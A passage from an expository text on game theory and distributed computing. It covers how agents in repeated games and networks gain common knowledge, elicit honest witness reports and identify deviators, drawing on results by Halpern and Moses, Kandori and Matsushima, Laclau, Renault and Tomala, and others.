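The rounds of a repeated game serve as a shared clock, since everyone acts at the same time and knows which round it is. Agents that run on separate machines and exchange messages may not have one. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show how much a shared clock matters.

They begin with a well-known puzzle about two generals on opposite hills. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. Without any messages, they would not attack.

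Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for an attack, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks even if it was lost. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must then attack too. One fewer message would therefore be enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. So the generals never attack, even when every message gets through.

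Halpern and Moses extend this to any group. If messages may be lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. The same is true if every message arrives but there is no limit on the delay. Two punishers who depend on such messages can therefore never be certain of striking together. If messages may be lost, no protocol can even guarantee that when one general attacks, the other eventually will, though a protocol can make this very likely.

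Even fast and reliable messages may not create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses imagine two machines, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after ε seconds. R2 sends D2 a message that does not state when it was sent.

- R2 has to wait ε seconds before it knows that D2 has the message.
- D2 may have received it at once, so D2 has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to know that R2 knows this.
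- D2 may also have received it late, so R2 has to wait 2ε seconds in all to know that D2 has reached that point.

Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the machines never reach common knowledge. This happens because they are uncertain about the delay, however short it is. If every message took exactly ε seconds, its content would be common knowledge ε seconds after it was sent. The same would be true if the machines shared a clock and R2 included the sending time in the message.

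Strictly speaking, agents without a perfectly shared clock can never gain new common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms that are often sufficient in practice. In one, every agent learns the fact by the time its own clock shows a set time. If the clocks differ by at most ε seconds, punishers who all start when their own clocks show that time will start within ε seconds of each other. When the effects of their punishments add up, this works as well as starting simultaneously.

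Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, redefine common knowledge in terms of what each agent knows when a particular event happens to it, rather than what everyone knows at one instant. Under this definition, a name can be common knowledge between agent 1 when it sends a report and agent 2 when it receives the report. This holds exactly when the two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. Guaranteed delivery of the report is therefore enough, however long it takes.

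In their version of the generals' problem, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each has to start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one sends a messenger who is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so common knowledge in the usual sense does not arise before sundown. They can still safely attack together if one starts preparing when he sends the messenger and the other when he receives the message. Punishers who only have to be ready by a deadline can coordinate in the same way. This does not work if messages may get lost, because the sender could then start preparing without the receiver ever doing so.

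Another remedy is to make the information public. *Common knowledge revisited* attributes the power of a public announcement to everyone hearing it simultaneously. In the model of *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (2009), common knowledge of new facts is likewise tied to messages sent to the whole group at once. Halpern and Moses give the example of processors whose only knowledge is the contents of a shared memory, so anything one of them knows is common knowledge.

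### When near certainty is enough

The generals refuse to accept any risk of attacking alone. If a failed punishment would do the players only limited harm, they can act on something weaker than knowledge. The standard weaker condition is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

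Suppose agent 1 sees agent 3 deviate and sends agent 2 a single message naming agent 3, which arrives with probability 0.99. Agent 1 will strike in the next round whether or not the message arrives, and agent 2 will strike if it gets the message. If the message arrives, agent 2 is certain of the deviator's name and agent 1 is 99% sure that agent 2 knows it, so the name is common 0.99-belief. If agent 1 gains 1 from striking together with agent 2 and loses less than 99 from striking alone, it does better to strike than to do nothing.

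Adding confirmations can do harm. In Rubinstein's 1989 game, two computers automatically confirm every message and every confirmation until one gets lost. Suppose again that each message has a 1% chance of being lost. If an agent is still waiting for a reply, either its own last message was lost (probability 1%) or that message arrived and the reply was lost (0.99%). So each agent always thinks it slightly more likely that its last message was lost, and that the other has therefore received one message fewer. These beliefs lead down step by step, as in the example with 100 units, to an agent that has heard nothing. If deviations are rare, that agent believes that none has occurred. The name is therefore not common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages get through.

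The sensible level of certainty thus depends on how bad a mistake would be. Gonczarowski and Moses find the same in their attack games. The generals need common knowledge in the new sense when a failed attack brings an infinite loss, and a corresponding form of common p-belief when the loss is finite.

A counterpart in repeated games is almost-public monitoring, where players receive separate signals that nearly always agree. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, call private monitoring ε-close to public monitoring if, for every signal and every combination of actions, the probability that all players receive that signal is within ε of its probability under public monitoring.

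Even very small disagreements can add up over time. If players punish forever after one bad signal, a signal that only one of them received in round 1 still determines that player's actions in round 100. Mailath and Morris showed in 2002 that an equilibrium built for public signals survives small disagreements if every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least some fixed amount and strategies depend only on a limited number of recent signals. With limited memory, players who disagree will agree again once they have received the same signals for long enough. Permanent punishment and the strategies usually used to prove the folk theorem lack this property.

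Hörner and Olszewski prove a folk theorem for almost-public monitoring using strategies with limited memory. The players alternate between long phases of ordinary play, in which the signals shift future payoffs from one player to another, and short phases in which they use their actions to tell each other what payoffs should come next. They can then forget what happened before. Hörner and Olszewski also point out that an earlier proof by Mailath and Morris wrongly assumed limited memory.

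Patient players can therefore use signals that point to particular suspects even though those signals are never quite common knowledge. But the conditions are strict. There must be at least as many possible signals as combinations of actions, so three players with two actions each need eight. Players also need a public lottery, and the memory they need grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. With two players, the theorem covers only payoffs that give both more than some equilibrium of the stage game does. Most importantly, the signals have to be nearly the same for everyone, which they are not in a network where one agent witnesses a deviation and another sees nothing.

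Communication can also help. In 2007 Fudenberg and Levine proved a folk theorem for two players who can talk to each other and whose information is close to common knowledge. The players deter deviations by threatening Nash reversion, which they can carry out without knowing who deviated.

### Can an algorithm tell whether detection is possible?

Someone designing a group of agents might want to check in advance whether the group could always identify a deviator. Berwanger and Ramanujam ask whether an algorithm can decide this for any given game and, when identification is possible, produce the strategies that achieve it. Their games have finitely many states, and each combination of actions determines the next state and the observations, without noise.

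They turn the problem into an "exposure game" with an extra player, Nature, who may at some point take over one of the players and act in that player's place. The others win if they all name the right player in the same round, and they lose if they name the wrong one or do not act together. If Nature never intervenes, the play must belong to the target set. The others can win this game exactly when the original game has a deviator-detection strategy. The accusation must be simultaneous and unanimous, so by Moses's theorem the players need common knowledge to win.

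When players cannot see the state of the game, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Berwanger and Ramanujam prove this by building a harder problem into detection. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can always decide whether two players with partial information can work together to reach a target against an opponent. Take any such problem and construct a game with four players, 1, 2, X and Y:

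1. Everyone repeats a fixed action. If player 1 or 2 stops, everyone sees who it was.
2. If X or Y stops, players 1 and 2 receive the same alarm in either case. They then have to play the coordination problem, with the deviator as their opponent.
3. The problem unfolds in the same way whether the deviator is X or Y. Only on reaching the target do players 1 and 2 see the name.

Players 1 and 2 can identify the deviator if and only if they can solve the coordination problem. No algorithm can decide for every game whether the coordination problem is solvable, so none can decide for every game whether the players can identify the deviator. Some of these games may still be easy to decide individually.

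The difficulty disappears if everyone sees the state and only the actions are hidden. This covers ordinary repeated games, which have just one state. The players are then unsure only about whether someone has deviated and who it is, and they can only learn more about this as play goes on.

The algorithm lets Nature secretly choose a suspect at the start and decide later whether to act in that suspect's place. It keeps a diagram of the possible suspects and links two of them whenever some player cannot tell which one Nature chose. Observations remove suspects and links. When no link connects the chosen suspect to any other, that suspect's name is common knowledge. Because the algorithm can track the whole diagram, it can treat the problem as a game without hidden information, for which standard methods exist. Berwanger and Ramanujam's extended abstract sketches the procedure and leaves the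 details of the construction to a full paper.

Berwanger and Ramanujam's example is a network of nodes that each beep or stay silent in every round. A silent node hears whether at least one of its neighbours beeped, but not which one or how many. The target might be that no more than a quarter of the nodes beep at once. They observe that detection is impossible unless the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any one node is removed. At least two nodes must observe each deviation, and the information must reach all the other nodes by two separate routes.

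This condition is not sufficient. A ring of four nodes, numbered in order, is 2-connected, but nodes 1 and 3 have the same neighbours, nodes 2 and 4. Suppose nodes 1 and 3 should both be silent, but node 3 beeps. If nodes 2 and 4 are listening, they hear a beep that could have come from either. Node 3 then follows the protocol as if it had been silent. Everything nodes 2 and 4 hear afterwards is the same as if node 1 had beeped and then done likewise, so they never find out which node beeped.

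Scheduled beeps do not solve the problem. If node 1 is due to beep, nobody can tell if node 3 beeps too, and if both are due to beep, either can stay silent unnoticed. So no protocol for this ring can identify every deviator. In a ring of five, no two nodes have the same pair of neighbours. If one node beeps when all should be silent, the two that hear it have only that neighbour in common, but they still have to combine what they heard using only beeps.

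Agents may be able to keep an agreement even when the algorithm gives a negative answer. Berwanger and Ramanujam note that if every play is acceptable, every set of strategies is an equilibrium, but identifying deviators can be just as hard as before. Bouyer and Thomasset's later method tests directly whether a Nash equilibrium with given payoffs exists, using a game between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. Eve proposes actions for everyone, and Adam either accepts them or picks a different next state that a single deviator could have brought about. Eve must propose the same action for a player in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart. She wins if accepting every proposal leads to the given payoffs and no possible deviator can do better. Eve has a winning strategy exactly when the equilibrium exists. Their game can be exponentially larger than the original, but it stays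 manageable when there are few players relative to the size of the original game's description.

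## Witness reports and false accusations

In the quota example, only agent 1 notices when agent 3 takes slightly more than its quota. If agent 1 announces this to the whole group, the accusation becomes common knowledge, but agent 2 still cannot tell whether it is true.

Agent 2 therefore has to respond the same way to a true accusation and a false one. If agent 2 helps punish agent 3, a bonus for punishers may tempt agent 1 to invent offences. If agent 2 ignores the accusation, agent 3 can exceed its quota freely. Nash reversion would hurt agent 1 too, which would remove its reason to lie but also make it prefer to keep quiet about a real offence.

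### A second witness

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, study games in which each player sees the actions of only some of the others and can make public announcements about them. They prove that if at least two other players observe each player, sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels.

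*Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) explains why these witnesses tell the truth. Both see the action without error, so their reports differ only if one of them lies. When the reports differ, the players punish both witnesses severely, so a witness who expects the other to be honest does best to be honest too. This protects the accused from a single lying witness, but not from two who agree to give the same false report.

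*Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau 2012) describes Ben-Porath and Kahneman's condition as both necessary and sufficient. If a player has only one observer, the other players hear the same announcements whether the player deviates in every round and always denies it or the observer makes a false accusation in every round. They need a response from which neither the player nor the observer can gain. In some games no such response exists, because whatever hurts the accused also benefits the accuser.

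In other games, one observer per deviation is enough. Obara mentions such a result by Galit Ashkenazi-Golan for threats of Nash reversion. The deviator can serve as the second witness if the agents' strategies require anyone who deviates to confess in the next round. Suppose agent 3 deviates and only agent 1 observes it. Agent 3 expects agent 1 to report the deviation, so denying it would not prevent the punishment. Agent 1 expects agent 3 to confess, so staying silent would not prevent it either. Neither has a reason to lie, provided that both are punished when their statements conflict.

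### Witnesses with noisy signals

When signals are noisy, honest witnesses sometimes disagree, and punishing them for every disagreement would be wasteful. The main example in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) is a group of firms that cannot see a rival's secret price cut but can partly infer it from their own sales. Kandori and Matsushima get the firms to share what they know by making each firm's future payoff independent of its own report.

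In the earlier example, worker 1 pays worker 2 when output is late, and worker 2 pays worker 1 when it is faulty. Suppose that only a third worker sees the output and reports on it. Worker 3 has no reason to lie, because worker 3 neither pays nor receives anything. With a share of the payments, worker 3 would report bad output even when the output was good. If a report of bad output led to a punishment that also hurt worker 3, worker 3 would report good output even when the output was bad.

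Somebody else has to testify about worker 3. Worker 2's signals could decide the payments between workers 1 and 3, for example. The method therefore needs at least three players, and the signals must contain enough information even when the players ignore the reports of both suspects. For every pair of players i and j, Kandori and Matsushima impose two conditions on the signals of the other n − 2 players. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, discuss what these conditions imply whenever the agreed actions produce an extreme feasible payoff:

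- Any deviation by i or j, including a random one, changes the probabilities of the outsiders' signals.
- No deviation by i changes these probabilities in the same direction as a deviation by j, or in exactly the opposite direction.

Deviations by i and j in the same direction would make payments between them useless, as in the team with one kind of bad output. Deviations in opposite directions would make it hard to raise or lower both payoffs together. A third condition is that when the other players hold someone to the minmax level, they can detect any profitable deviation by a punisher without relying on the target's report.

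The pair conditions resemble pairwise full rank, but they use only the signals of disinterested witnesses, the players outside the pair. Obara notes that, for typical probabilities, these outsiders need at least as many possible combinations of signals as the number of signals pairwise full rank requires, which is three if every player has two actions. So one outsider who sees only "good" or "bad" is not enough, but two such outsiders have four possible combinations between them.

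### Why witnesses hold their reports back

When the reports do not distinguish between the two suspects, the players have to punish both, and honest players suffer losses from false alarms. Pearce and colleagues showed that these losses shrink if the players learn several outcomes together. Witnesses with private signals can arrange this themselves by reporting only at the end of a block of T rounds.

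Suppose worker 3 sees only whether output is good or bad. It is bad with probability 0.1 if both other workers work and 0.5 if one of them shirks. After each block, the players punish workers 1 and 2 only if output was bad in all T rounds. If a worker shirks once, the probability of this rises from 0.1ᵀ to 0.5 × 0.1ᵀ⁻¹. The punishment therefore has to cost each worker g/(0.4 × 0.1ᵀ⁻¹). Leaving aside discounting within the block, the figures are:

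| Rounds in a block | Punishment needed | Average loss per worker and round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5g | g/4 |
| 2 | 25g | g/8 |
| 5 | 25,000g | g/20 |

The expected loss per block is g/4 whatever the block's length, so the loss per round approaches zero as blocks get longer. But the punishment grows so quickly with block length that only extremely patient workers have that much to lose.

*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) uses delayed reports to prove a folk theorem for three or more players, based on threats of Nash reversion. Compte also shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. The folk theorem requires each player to be monitored by two separate groups that exclude that player. When players i and j make payments to each other, the others can then judge j by the reports of a group that does not contain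 i. As in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's theorem, each player needs two sources of evidence, but here each source may be a group whose signals are informative only in combination.

Delay works only if the players get no hint of what the witnesses have seen until the block ends. Compte therefore assumes that the players' signals are independent as long as everyone follows the agreement. Obara points out that even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle, because getting arbitrarily close to efficiency requires ever longer blocks.

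Obara's own method uses the correlation to check the reports. At the end of the block, a public lottery gives a player a good or bad mark for each round, with chances that depend on everyone's reports, including the player's own. The chances are set up so that

- an honest player who follows the agreement has the same chance of a bad mark whatever signal that player receives, and
- any deviation, false report or combination of the two raises that chance.

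The players carry out the punishment only if every mark in the block is bad. An honest player's signals carry no information about the marks, so the player can't learn from them that shirking has become safe. The method works if each of the player's signals, together with the agreed action, predicts the others' signals in a way that no other action-signal pair, or random mix of such pairs, can imitate. A false report then looks odd next to the other reports. Only one player needs to satisfy this condition, because payments to and from that player can give the others simpler incentives. The method also works with two players.

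Compte's and Obara's results cover different cases. Compte assumes that signals are independent, which is very special, but Obara's condition fails under independence because nothing the other players saw could then contradict a false report. Both use threats of Nash reversion in their main theorems. Sugaya's later theorem for such threats requires much less information. It requires only that, for each player, some other player's signals can statistically distinguish all of that player's actions, with no condition on pairs of suspects. If two players send statistically unlikely messages, nobody may be able to tell which of them is lying, but a long return to the stage-game equilibrium punishes both.

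### Making honesty strictly better

A witness whose payoff does not depend on the report is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a tiny bribe from a suspect could change the report. The players can prevent this by rewarding witnesses whose reports agree, provided that the witnesses' signals are correlated.

For example, suppose two witnesses each receive a false alarm in 10% of rounds. When one receives a false alarm, the other does too with probability 0.6. Each gets a bonus of 1 if their reports match. If the other witness is honest, a witness with an alarm expects a bonus of 0.6 from reporting it and 0.4 from concealing it. A witness without an alarm expects about 0.96 from reporting no alarm and 0.04 from inventing one. Lying therefore lowers the expected bonus by at least 0.2.

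If the false alarms were independent, the bonus would encourage a witness to conceal an alarm. In equilibrium every alarm is false, so a witness with an alarm would expect the other to report one only 10% of the time. Even with correlated alarms, two witnesses who coordinated could make their reports match every time by never reporting anything. The theorems in this area rule out lies by one player at a time.

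McLean and colleagues study equilibria in which honesty is strictly better. They fix an amount η above 0 and require that any change in a player's action or report that has some effect on play cost that player at least η, valued in the current round. Their folk theorem uses two main conditions on the public messages:

- Detectability: if a player can change actions and reports without changing the probabilities of the messages, the change must cost the player at least η in the stage game.
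- Identifiability: if one player's deviation and another's change these probabilities in the same or exactly opposite directions, each deviation must cost the player who makes it at least η in the stage game.

Both conditions use the messages of all players, including the two suspects. They are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's conditions on pairs if players can report everything they see. (A stricter version of detectability, which ignores one player's messages, applies when the others give that player the best or worst possible payoff.)

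McLean and colleagues also require each player to have a best outcome and a minmax outcome in which the player's own action yields at least η more than any alternative. The contribution game satisfies this condition for η up to 0.4, since shirking always yields 0.4 more than contributing. In many other games, a player held to the minmax level is indifferent between actions, so the condition fails. The theorem also uses the minmax level that punishers can reach without randomising, which may be higher than the usual one.

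A one-off bribe smaller than η cannot buy a false report in such an equilibrium. McLean and colleagues show that this protection cannot be much stronger when players are very patient. No equilibrium can make every lie harm the liar as much as losing a fixed amount in every later round would.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

Laclau studies players in a network who observe only their own payoffs, not one another's actions. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and their neighbours' actions. It contains no noise and changes whenever a single neighbour changes action. A player who gets an unexpected payoff therefore knows that some neighbour has deviated, but often not which one. The players can talk to the whole group.

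Let N(i) be the set of player i's neighbours. Laclau's condition is that, for every pair of players i and j,

N(i) without j ≠ N(j) without i.

Leaving out i and j themselves matters when the two are neighbours. In a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, the two remaining sets are identical, so the condition fails. It also fails in a star, because the centre is every outer player's only neighbour. A ring of four fails for the same reason as it did with beeping nodes, while a ring of five satisfies the condition. Adding links can therefore make the condition fail. In a firm where everyone's pay depends on everyone's effort, a drop in pay could be anyone's fault. If pay depends only on the work of a few direct colleagues, staff may be able to identify who slacked by comparing whose pay fell.

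Every round, each player publicly lists the players who, as far as that player knows, did not deviate in the previous round:

- A player who has noticed nothing lists themselves and their neighbours.
- A player with a surprising payoff lists everyone except their neighbours.
- A player who has deviated confesses by listing everyone else.

The group normally clears anyone who appears on at least two lists. Suppose player k deviates and player j is innocent. By the condition on neighbours, some third player is a neighbour of exactly one of them and can tell that j is innocent. Player j, the third player and k, who confesses, all put j on their lists, so j appears on at least two even if one of them lies.

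Laclau illustrates the method with four players in a line, 1–2–3–4:

| List from | Nobody deviates | Player 2 deviates and confesses | Player 1 deviates and denies it, or player 2 falsely reports a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Player 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Player 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Player 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

If player 2 deviates, each of the others appears on at least three lists and player 2 appears on none. In the last column, however, player 1's only neighbour is player 2, so players 3 and 4 cannot tell whether player 1 is guilty or player 2 is lying.

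The group responds by punishing both suspects. It can always do this when one suspect's only neighbour is the other, because nobody else is linked to both and so no punisher has to choose between them. Players 1 and 3 hold down player 2's payoff, and player 2 holds down player 1's. Afterwards, neither suspect gets the full bonus that the others receive, so player 2 gains nothing from a false accusation and player 1 gains nothing from a false denial. A false confession by player 1 leads to the same punishment.

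Laclau's scheme punishes player 1 along with player 2 even when everyone knows that player 2 alone deviated. Otherwise player 2 might prefer one of the two punishments and could use its announcements to choose it. An innocent player who depends on a single neighbour therefore shares the risk of that neighbour's misconduct, although in equilibrium nobody carries out the punishment.

Under the scheme described so far, a deviator neither gains nor loses by confessing. Laclau shows that a small later bonus can make confessing strictly better, as long as it is smaller than the bonus for punishers.

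Laclau proves that if the condition on neighbours holds and the players can raise or lower each payoff separately, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels. If it fails, there are payoffs for which this is impossible. In the example, players j and k have the same neighbours, one of whom is player i, and each can choose C or D:

1. Under the agreement, j and k choose C, while i chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. All three average about 1.
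2. Player i gets about 1 if j and k make the same choice and 0 if they do not. If j tosses a coin between C and D, i's payoffs look the same as if k did so.
3. The deviator can also imitate the messages of an innocent player who faces a guilty one. Nobody can then tell whether j or k deviated.
4. One of i's actions gives a coin-tossing j nothing and a coin-tossing k an average of 4. The other does the reverse.

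If player i takes the first action in a share b of rounds, player j gets 4(1 − b) by deviating and player k gets 4b by deviating. These payoffs add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, compared with about 1 under the agreement. Player i therefore has no response that deters both players.

### Giving witnesses a reason to look

These results assume that witnesses watch the other players. If watching is costly, players who are sure that the others will keep to the agreement have no reason to do it, so nobody sees the first deviation. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) study players who see one another's actions exactly if they incur a cost and otherwise receive only a noisy signal. Nobody can see who is watching, so the players cannot directly punish a player for not watching.

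Making the players' behaviour unpredictable is not enough. A player whose best action is the same whatever the others did still gains nothing from knowing. The strategy that Miyagawa and colleagues construct therefore also tests what the players have seen. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Players usually cooperate, but each makes a small, profitable deviation with a low probability.
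2. After some rounds, chosen by a public lottery, all players watch what the others have just done.
3. The lottery then picks one player. If that player deviated, a punishment may follow, with a probability that makes the player indifferent between deviating and cooperating.
4. If no punishment follows, the lottery picks a player to examine. That player has to show, through the choice of an action, whether a certain other player cooperated.
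5. A referee, whose noisy signal depends on this action, approves or disapproves through an action of its own. Approval raises the examined player's future payoff.

A player who did not watch has to guess in step 4. Suppose the discount factor in the contribution game is 0.999 and the agents watch after 1% of rounds. If the lottery in step 3 picks an agent who shirked, there then has to be about a 15% chance that all agents shirk from then on.

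Miyagawa and colleagues prove a folk theorem that holds for any cost of watching, provided that each player's action affects somebody's free signal. If watching costs 5 and players do it once in 1,000 rounds, the average cost is only 0.005 a round. If the cost is higher, the players just have to be more patient. The players also don't need to exchange messages, unlike those in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's earlier theorem on costly observation, published in 2003.

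A mediator can simplify such tests. *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. The players see only a shared signal, good or bad, which depends on how many of them cooperate. The mediator usually tells each player privately to cooperate, but occasionally tells one to defect. It reveals these instructions after the signal arrives.

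If the mediator told only one player to defect, the signal tests whether the other obeyed. After a good signal, the player told to defect transfers w in future payoffs to the other, and after a bad signal the transfer goes the other way. Suppose that the signal is bad with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when zero, one or two players defect, and that the mediator tells each player to defect 5% of the time. An obedient player breaks even on these transfers. A player who secretly defects gains 1, but there is a 5% chance that the other was told to defect, in which case the secret defector loses 0.8w on average. A transfer of 25 is therefore enough to deter defection.

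Each player then averages 0.95. Without the mediator, the formula for the team gives at most 0.75 to two players who always treated each other alike. The signal alone cannot identify the defector, but it can once the players know who had permission to defect. This does not work if a second defection leaves the signal unchanged or cancels the effect of the first. In that case, patient players can still cooperate, but the mediator has to collect information over long blocks and punish both players when the evidence is bad.

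The same approach can test a witness. Renault and Tomala's mediator did this by occasionally telling player 1 to defect and then checking player 2's report. Suppose that watching lowers a witness's payoff by 0.1 a round and that the mediator plants a deviation in 5% of rounds. A witness who stops watching gains 0.1 a round but misses the planted deviations, so a penalty of 2 for each miss is enough to keep the witness watching. The witness could also accuse someone every round without looking, but a penalty of 0.11 for each accusation when the mediator has planted nothing deters this. That penalty does not discourage reports of real deviations, because a witness who expects everyone to follow instructions will assume that any deviation was planted and report it.

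## Passing the name through a network

The witnesses described so far could speak directly to the whole group. In many groups, people see the work of only a few colleagues and talk only to them, so a report has to pass from one person to the next. Anyone along the way may have a reason to change it.

Suppose the players form a network. Each sees their neighbours' actions without noise and exchanges messages only with them. Whether everyone can learn a deviator's name depends on the shape of the network.

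### Why one route is not enough

Four players are arranged in a line, 1–2–3–4. Player 1 deviates, player 2 sees it and tells player 3, and player 3 tells player 4. Player 4 would have heard the same report if player 3 had made it up.

Laclau (2012), in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, gives an application where this matters, a partnership whose members share its profit. The group punishes a member for slacking by cutting that member's share, which raises everyone else's, so player 3 gains if the group believes a false report about player 1. Player 3 can also suppress a true report, for instance to avoid taking part in a punishment that would lower player 3's own payoff.

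Asking player 3 more questions would not help. *Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) points out that someone who controls all the traffic between two parts of a network can simulate a conversation that never took place. Player 3 can work out what player 2 would have said at every step if player 1 had deviated, and answer accordingly.

A 2-connected network has no such cut-off point, because it stays connected when any one member is removed. In *Repeated proximity games*, Renault and Tomala (1998) prove that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the network is 2-connected. In any other network, there are games in which the players cannot sustain some feasible payoffs above their minmax levels. Other agreements may still work in these networks, especially if Nash reversion is enough to support them.

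In Bouyer and Thomasset's model, players cannot send messages and have to communicate through their actions. They agree at the start on a "fingerprint" for each player, a short sequence of actions that serves as the player's name. Those who see a deviation play the deviator's fingerprint, and their neighbours pass it on. If each player has two actions, three rounds are enough to distinguish eight names. All of a player's neighbours see the same actions, so a liar cannot name different deviators to different neighbours.

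When observation goes only one way, Renault and Tomala require two separate one-way routes from every player to every other. A ring of three in which player 2 watches player 1, player 3 watches player 2 and player 1 watches player 3 fails this test. Only player 2 sees what player 1 does, so player 3 cannot check player 2's accusation against player 1.

### Two routes, or two witnesses with keys

Tomala (2011), in *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems*, studies players who know who their own neighbours are but not what the rest of the network looks like. They need a protocol that publicly reveals the name of anyone who takes a faulty action. Tomala proves two theorems:

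- Without authentication keys, such a protocol exists exactly when the network is 2-connected.
- If the players can share authentication keys, it exists exactly when the network is 2-edge-connected, which means that it stays in one piece when any single link is removed.

An authentication key is a secret shared by two players that lets one check that a message from the other arrived unaltered. For example, players 2 and 4 might secretly agree on two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 37 and 58. To accuse player m, player 2 attaches the remainder when 37m + 58 is divided by 101, which is 95 for player 1. If player 3 carries the message and wants to change the name to player 5, player 3 has to guess the new remainder. Seeing the 95 does not help, because every remainder is still equally likely, so the forgery succeeds with probability 1/101. Larger numbers make forgery less likely, and the pair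 uses new numbers for each message.

Two simple rules show why these conditions are sufficient when only one player ever deviates. Without keys, each message carries a list of the players it has passed through, and every recipient adds the name of the player who sent it. A player who did not see the deviation believes an accusation only if it arrives by two routes that have nobody in common except the accused. If the accusation is true, everyone but the accused is honest, and a 2-connected network always contains two such routes. If it is false, it came from a single liar whose name is on every list, so no two routes meet this test.

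With keys, a player believes an accusation once two different witnesses have confirmed it in authenticated messages. A single liar can supply only one confirmation. A true accusation always gets two, even if the deviator splits the network by blocking all messages, because each part it cuts off contains at least two witnesses. If a part contained only one, the link between that witness and the deviator would be that part's only link to the rest of the network, so the network would not be 2-edge-connected.

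Three small networks show how the conditions differ.

In the line 1–2–3–4, player 3 can invent a report if there are no keys, as described above. Keys prove who wrote a message, so they stop player 3 from forging one from player 2, but nobody can check whether what player 2 writes is true. If player 2 accuses player 1 and player 1 denies it, players 3 and 4 still cannot tell whether player 1 or player 2 is lying, just as when everyone could speak to the whole group.

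Suppose four players are arranged in a ring, 1–2–3–4–1. If player 1 deviates, players 2 and 4 both see it and tell player 3. If player 2 falsely accuses player 1, player 4 does not confirm the accusation, and player 3 rejects it. Unlike the beeping nodes, these players can tell their neighbours apart.

In a network of two triangles that share player 3, players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and so are players 3, 4 and 5. If player 1 deviates, players 2 and 3 see it, but players 4 and 5 hear of it only through player 3. Without keys, player 3 could have invented player 2's account as well as its own. With keys, player 2 can send players 4 and 5 a confirmation that player 3 cannot forge. If player 3 falsely accuses player 1, it can throw away player 2's denial but cannot produce player 2's confirmation, so players 4 and 5 reject the accusation. If player 3 deviates, everyone sees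 it directly.

| Network | Stays in one piece without any one member | Stays in one piece without any one link | Protocol without keys | Protocol with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | No | No | No | No |
| Two triangles | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Keys thus solve the problem of a player through whom all messages must pass, but not that of a player with only one observer on one side of the network.

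### When a different player may lie next

Both rules assume that only the deviator lies. This assumption is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but it does not ensure that the witnesses will want to report what they saw.

Suppose player 1 deviates in the ring and player 4 then keeps quiet, perhaps because punishing player 1 would lower player 4's payoff. Player 3 hears an accusation from player 2 and nothing from player 4. It would hear the same if player 2 had invented the accusation, so it rejects the accusation even though it is true.

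To rule this out, the strategy must be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the counterpart of a subgame-perfect equilibrium for players who must form beliefs about moves they did not see. Laclau and Benso both note that earlier theorems on local communication impose no such requirement. However, an early version of Renault and Tomala's *Repeated Proximity Games* announces an extension to sequential equilibrium, a closely related concept.

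A majority vote over three routes can fail. In an example from Laclau and colleagues, each route has two intermediaries. One intermediary changes the message on the first route in one round, and another changes it on the second route in the next. Only one player lies in each round, but two of the three copies end up false. A majority vote over five routes would work, but their protocol needs only two.

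Laclau had already constructed a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for four players. The only 2-connected networks of four players are the ring, the ring with one diagonal and the complete network. Benso extends the result to any number of players, using a protocol similar to that of Laclau and colleagues. At most one player may deviate or lie in each round, but that player can change from round to round.

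### Benso's protocol

Let n be the number of players in the longest ring that the network contains. The protocol works as follows:

1. In every round, each player broadcasts a message to their neighbours. It contains a report (the name of a deviator and the round of the deviation, or a blank), a new random number between 0 and 1, and a list of complaints about false messages.
2. Players who know of a deviation repeat the report in every round. The others leave the report blank.
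3. A complaint consists of a neighbour's name, a round and a number. If the neighbour lied in that round, it is the random number that the neighbour sent with the lie. Otherwise the complainant fills in a made-up number.
4. Players pass on any complaint about someone who is not their neighbour. If they fail to do so in one round, they do it in the next.
5. The time after a deviation is divided into n − 3 blocks of 2n − 3 rounds. A report contains the round of the deviation, so anyone who receives it can work out when the blocks begin and end.
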